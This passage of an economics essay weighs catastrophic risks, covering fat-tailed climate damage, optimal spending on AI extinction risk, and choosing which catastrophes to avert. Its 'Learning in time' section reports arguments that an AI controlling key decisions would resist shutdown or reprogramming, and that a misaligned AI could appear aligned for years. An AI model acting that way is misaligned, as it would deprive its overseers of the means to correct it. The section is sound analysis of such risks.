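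With η = 1 and a 1% discount for the passage of time alone, the exponent is about 9 in DICE and 3.5 in PAGE, so both have finite averages. In FUND it is about 0.6 when losses to poor regions get extra weight and 1.0 when they don't. Raising the discount to 3% lifts FUND's exponent to about 3.5, because the largest uncertainties lie in the distant future. Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers and found an exponent between 1.1 and 1.2, depending on how they weighted the papers. The errors were too large to rule out a value below 1.

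The models differ mainly in how they treat damage. DICE treats it as a percentage of income, so some income always remains. FUND subtracts damage from income, so damage can take all of it. PAGE also subtracts damage, but draws its parameters from triangular distributions with fixed upper and lower limits. PAGE's thin tail therefore reflects its designers' choice of inputs and is little evidence about the climate. Anthoff and Tol recommend that modellers run such tests routinely before anyone uses their results for policy. That would at least reveal cases where an average does not exist, although a model that passes may do so because it leaves out the extremes.

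### A probability for AI

All of these methods need data or a model that generates some. Conte and Kelly report that the best-fitting normal distribution for American hurricanes implies that 1% of storms cause more than $31.1 billion of damage. Three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 exceeded that, and a formal test rejected a thin tail.

There is no comparable record for AI, and nobody would be left to record extinction. All the countries in Nordhaus's sample had survivors whose output he could measure, and a longer series of the same kind would also contain no extinctions. Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" in a list of events that justify attention to tails, but he doesn't estimate its probability.

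Economists who study AI therefore assume a probability of disaster. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a one-time risk of extinction that arrives after a decade or so and that spending can lower. If s is the share of income spent, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He takes a risk of 1% and values a life at $10 million, about 180 times annual consumption per person. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which he offers as a lower bound that excludes the value of future generations.

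The willingness-to-pay formula gives a far higher figure than Jones's rule for the same risk and value of life. It can be rewritten as w/(1 − w) = qλ, which is Jones's rule without the effectiveness term. With a risk (q) of 1% and a value of life (λ) of 180, the willingness to pay (w) is 64%, but that is for removing the whole risk. Jones assumes that spending removes only part of it. In his lower bound, a 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by 0.01%.

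Jones's fuller model gives larger numbers. In its baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives figures from 5.9% to 29.5%, the highest of which assumes modest concern for future generations. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the draws and zero in a third of them, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little to reduce it. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, "straightforward to justify".

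The larger figures appear too high on Jones's own assumptions. In his baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but it costs about $85,000 a person. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values a life at 180 times one year's consumption. In consistent units, the value would be 18 times ten years' consumption.

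Correcting this has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. The recommendation of 15.8% then applies to a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% that Jones gives for a risk of 0.5% applies to a risk of 5%. In the corrected model, optimal spending is zero at his baseline risk of 1% and becomes positive only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The lower bound of 1.8% still holds as a share of a single year's GDP, which is about 0.18% a year over a decade. These corrections are inferences from Jones's equations.

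Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the effectiveness figure of 0.01 in his conference discussion of the paper. Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a 0.3% risk of death. Lashkari replied that the deaths and the costs of the response were clear in the pandemic, but it is less clear what spending on AI safety would achieve. He offered climate change as another comparison; the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on preventing it. He also pointed out that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how quickly it develops, so a society can't choose its safety budget separately from how much AI it builds.

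Lashkari also asked whether the decision-maker should be averse to ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse decision-maker considers a range of plausible probabilities and picks the action that does best under the worst of them. Since extinction is the worst outcome, this means using the highest probability of extinction in the range. The budget would then depend on where the range ends, a difficulty similar to the one Weitzman found with cutting off a tail.

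### Whether to use the number

Jones supports his risk figure with a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the means were above 10%. The choice of figure changes how much spending the corrected version of Jones's model justifies, from none at a 1% risk to about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk.

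It also matters whether one uses the median or the mean of the responses. For a single event that either happens or doesn't, someone who gives equal credence to a 1% and a 9% risk should act as if the risk were 5%. Uncertainty about the probability matters only through its effect on the average, unlike uncertainty about the spread in Weitzman's model. Expected-value reasoning therefore favours the mean if each respondent's estimate is treated like one of Weitzman's rival models, but a few extreme answers can change the mean a lot. Adding respondents helps little if they share the same mistakes, which was the problem with the 22 climate studies.

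Lashkari lists several reasons to suspect shared mistakes, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in 2024, arguing that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters normally rely on a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and they think neither exists for extinction by AI. The usual reply is that leaving the risk out of a cost-benefit analysis effectively sets its probability to zero, which is also an estimate and has no better evidence behind it. This is a good reason not to ignore the risk, but it doesn't show that 5% is a better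 estimate than 0.5%.

How much that matters depends on the size of the budget. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures are cheap enough that a tiny reduction in risk would justify them, so people who disagree widely about the risk could still agree to fund them. But on Jones's assumptions, with the units corrected, spending several per cent of GDP every year is worthwhile only if the risk is well above 2.4%, and the evidence for a figure that high is mostly the kind of expert judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

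## Several catastrophes at once, and remedies that carry risks

A government could not decide what to do from the probability of disaster alone, even if everyone agreed on it. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem does not include policy. It gives the value of an extra unit of consumption in a future that nobody in the model can change. Nordhaus adds a variable for the strength of climate policy and asks at what point a little more effort stops being worthwhile. The answer depends on how much the extra effort changes expected welfare, and a best policy can exist even if expected welfare is infinitely bad. An asteroid that no technology can stop therefore has no bearing on the budget, however fat-tailed the risk. AI budgets also depend on how much the effort helps, which is why Jones's spending rule has a term for effectiveness.

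### Many claims on one income

The problem gets worse when there is more than one danger. In a passage that Weitzman quotes, Nordhaus warned that people who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" about all the infinitely bad things that might happen.

The willingness-to-pay formula from Weitzman's model shows that the difficulty remains when losses are finite. Suppose climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and AI each carry an independent 0.5% chance of ending society, and λ is 100. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to remove any one of these risks. Those four amounts add up to 133%, but society would give up only about two-thirds of its consumption to remove all four risks together. Four separate cost-benefit analyses could therefore approve projects that society cannot afford together.

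Weitzman called Nordhaus's objection "guilt by association". He replied that each of the other dangers on the list might deserve its own analysis, but that their existence was no reason to ignore climate change. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses climate change because the list is long, but it doesn't explain how to divide one income among several dangers when each, considered alone, could justify spending a large part of it.

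### Choosing which catastrophes to avert

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that large protective projects affect one another through total consumption. An unaddressed danger makes people poorer in expectation, so when η is above 1, protecting what they have from other dangers becomes more valuable. Paying for protection also makes people poorer, so each further payment hurts more.

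In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. With η = 2 and no discounting, total welfare is the sum of −1/C at the two dates, where C is consumption.

| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
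| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% to avert either catastrophe while the other remains, so each project is worth its cost when assessed alone. Once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only 33%, which is less than it costs, so the best policy is to avert either one but not both.

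Their general model has catastrophes that strike at random and can strike repeatedly. Suppose society would give up a share w of consumption to avert a catastrophe, and the project costs a share τ. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

In "Averting Catastrophes", Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck assign each project a benefit, B, and a cost, K. They score a set of projects by adding 1 to the sum of the Bs and dividing by the product of the (1 + K)s, and argue that society should choose the set with the highest score. They summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". If society is already averting one catastrophe with benefit B₁, a second project is worthwhile only if its ratio of B to K exceeds 1 + B₁.

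Under this rule, a government can choose badly by starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list. Suppose η = 2 and society faces three catastrophes. Averting the worst is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either of the others is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If society could avert only one, it should choose the worst, which scores 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the two lesser catastrophes scores 1.41. With log utility (η = 1), society can judge each catastrophe separately and should avert it if doing so is worth more than it costs. With a high enough η, society should avert only one.

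Martin and Pindyck then applied the rule to seven real dangers, using figures they call rough. The average losses below follow from their parameters.

| Catastrophe | Expected events per year | Average loss | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? (η = 2 / η = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | yes / yes |
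| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | no / yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | yes / yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | yes / no |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | yes / yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | yes / no |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | no / no |

All seven projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test at both values of η, but society should carry out only five of them if η = 2 and four if η = 4. The climate project is rejected at η = 2 but accepted at η = 4, because a higher η gives more weight to rare, severe losses. So even if Weitzman is right about the importance of the climate tail, whether climate policy belongs in the budget still depends on η.

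AI is not among the seven catastrophes that Martin and Pindyck consider. Their formulas imply that if society paid to remove an eighth danger, its best choice among the other seven would be the same as if the eighth had never existed. Leaving the eighth in place would make projects to avert the others more attractive. Martin and Pindyck treat a policy that prevents both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism as one project with two benefits, and the same would apply to AI safeguards that also made it harder to design a pathogen.

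This matters less when projects are cheap. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost well under 1% of American GDP a year, and its measured benefits are also a small share of GDP. The ordinary test works well at that scale. Jones's larger recommendations for AI, at several per cent of GDP or more, would compete seriously with other projects.

Extinction does not fit the model. Martin and Pindyck's utility function is always negative when η is above 1, so counting extinction as zero utility would make it an improvement. They convert deaths into lost consumption. If a life is worth six times lifetime consumption, people would pay as much to avoid a given chance of death as to avoid losing a share of consumption at least five times as large. A disaster that kills 10% of people then counts as a loss of at least half of consumption. One that kills 20% counts as a loss of all consumption, so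 the model cannot treat a deadlier disaster as worse.

Martin and Pindyck's model also requires that the tails not be too fat, because expected utility is finite only if the Pareto exponent of each loss exceeds η − 1. Their climate catastrophe has an exponent of 4, so expected utility is no longer finite once η reaches 5. They can therefore rank catastrophes only by excluding the case that the dismal theorem describes.

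### Remedies with tails of their own

Some remedies are dangerous too. Weitzman asked how the tail of climate change compares with those of nuclear power, geoengineering and carbon storage on the ocean floor. In his reply to Nordhaus, he accepted that reflecting sunlight into space might be the only way to cool the planet quickly in an emergency, but said it had fat-tailed problems of its own. If both the danger and its remedy have an infinite expected loss, the theorem is no help in choosing between them.

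The science writer Ron Bailey extends the point by asking why nobody has applied the theorem to the chance that bad government policy will wreck civilisation. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage in *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* and sees no way around the challenge.

The objection does defeat the view that any nonzero chance of ruin justifies action, because acting and not acting both carry such a chance. But Weitzman also asked how much people know about each danger. Centuries of experience with taxes and regulation suggest that a carbon tax is unlikely to end civilisation. People have much less experience with a worldwide authority strong enough to stop AI development, so Bailey's challenge has more force against that remedy. Neither Bailey nor Caplan distinguishes between remedies in this way.

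If losses are finite, we can subtract the risk a remedy creates from the risk it removes. Suppose AI carries a 5% risk of extinction and a worldwide ban carries a 1% risk, perhaps because enforcing it could start a war. Society should then base its willingness to pay for the ban on the difference, about four percentage points. If the ban were more dangerous than AI, society should refuse it even if it were free.

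### What stopping AI would give up

Slowing AI could also mean losing its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction those benefits would justify. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Under these assumptions, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk). Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times a year's consumption, so in this model society should continue.

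The time it takes to go from six to ten depends on η. With log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With η = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start the AI, for either value of η.

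Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or growth rises permanently from 2% a year to 10%. He also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite, and one that halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept in each case.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
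|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When η is above 1, even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount of utility, so it justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because for each person a lower chance of dying from disease offsets a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe. Concern for future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also lowers the death rate, since future people would live longer too.

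Jones leaves out the possibility of AI protecting people from other catastrophes. This protection would directly offset the risk from AI. If AI removed a separate 1% risk of extinction, the 4.9% in the table would rise to about 5.8%.

Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that growth of around 30% a year is possible only if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, because human decision-making is too slow. Without a takeover, growth stays at 1.75%. With a 3% discount rate and η = 1.5, their planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone immediately. The limit falls to about 0.001% with η = 2 and rises to 45% with log utility.

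They also consider dangers that arrive later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner with η = 1.5 would build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. In another scenario, the annual risk of extinction rises slowly as consumption grows. The planner then prefers not to build the technology when η is 1.5 or 2, unless consumption has practically no effect on the risk.

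Most of the gap between these results and Jones's comes from how highly each model values being alive. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With η = 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. If their planner used Jones's value, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. These figures are inferred from their tables.

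A very high value might still be right for humanity as a whole. Growiec and Prettner note that humanity may have reason to fear extinction more than individuals fear their own deaths, because births can replace individuals but not all of humanity. By contrast, the economist Joshua Gans reports that Judy Chevalier inferred a value of only about $750,000 per life from what society spends on asteroid defence. The case for refusing to build AI therefore depends heavily on the same value that Weitzman could not determine for the climate.

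### Learning in time

In both models, the choice is whether to accept a gamble, but society may be able to proceed carefully and change course if things go wrong. Nordhaus made this argument about the climate. According to Bailey's summary in Caplan's post, Nordhaus looked for conditions under which his climate model would produce a catastrophe, which he defined as a fall of at least half in world consumption per person. The model produced one only with a climate sensitivity of 10°C, damage that set in rapidly at 3°C of warming, and no attempt to prevent the disaster. Even with all the physical and damage settings at extreme values, people had eighty years to cut emissions to zero.

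Weitzman replied that this relied on "an article of faith". About 70% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after ten years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years. So by the time people learned they were far out in the tail, it might be too late to do much about it. He accepted that waiting to learn would be a sensible part of policy for quickly reversible harms, such as those from ozone and other pollutants that soon leave the air.

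By that standard, today's AI systems look easier to correct than the climate. A company can withdraw or retrain a faulty model, and small failures can reveal problems before systems become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The April 2026 version of Growiec and Prettner's paper describes the industry's main plan as a form of this gradual approach, in which developers would use each generation of AI to help align a slightly more capable successor. The paper also cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which a society that sees the risk of extinction growing spends more on safety and eventually reduces it.

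Growiec and Prettner think Aschenbrenner and Trammell's result no longer holds after an AI takeover, because it assumes that people are still in charge. An AI that controls the important decisions would resist being switched off or reprogrammed, since either would stop it from achieving its goals, so people would have to get those goals right before it took over. They add that competition between developers leaves little time to do so. An AI could also appear well aligned for years, until a new technology or a slow build-up of side effects exposed a flaw in its goals, and by then nobody could correct it.

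Gans is more optimistic, although his argument is about incentives, not learning. He argues that people are not slowing AI development now because AI is too valuable, and that for the same reason they would not threaten a superintelligent AI's existence, so it would have no need to kill them to protect itself. He expects the significant risks to come earlier, from people who use AI maliciously.

This addresses only one motive. In Growiec and Prettner's simplest scenario, the AI pursues some goal of its own with energy and materials that people need, even though nothing threatens it. Correction would also be harder if, as Gans assumes, AI is too valuable to slow down today, because it may then be too valuable to switch off when the first serious warning comes.

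Waiting before building a more powerful system keeps the chance to learn, but it also delays the system's benefits. Jones notes that delay might be the best choice if the risk can be lowered in the meantime, though he doesn't calculate how long to wait. By his equations, if η = 2 and the AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, a year's delay is roughly as bad as adding 0.6 percentage points of extinction risk when the risk is small to begin with. This is mainly because more people die of ordinary causes during the wait. If the AI wouldn't lower the death rate, the figure is 0.2 points. Delay does less harm when the risk is high, because society then has less to gain from building the AI at once.

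According to the table above, a society facing a 20% risk should build such an AI rather than never build one. On the same assumptions, it should still wait ten years if that would bring the risk below about 17%. Whether a delay could achieve this depends on how much researchers can learn from systems too weak to take over, and on whether those lessons still hold for stronger ones.
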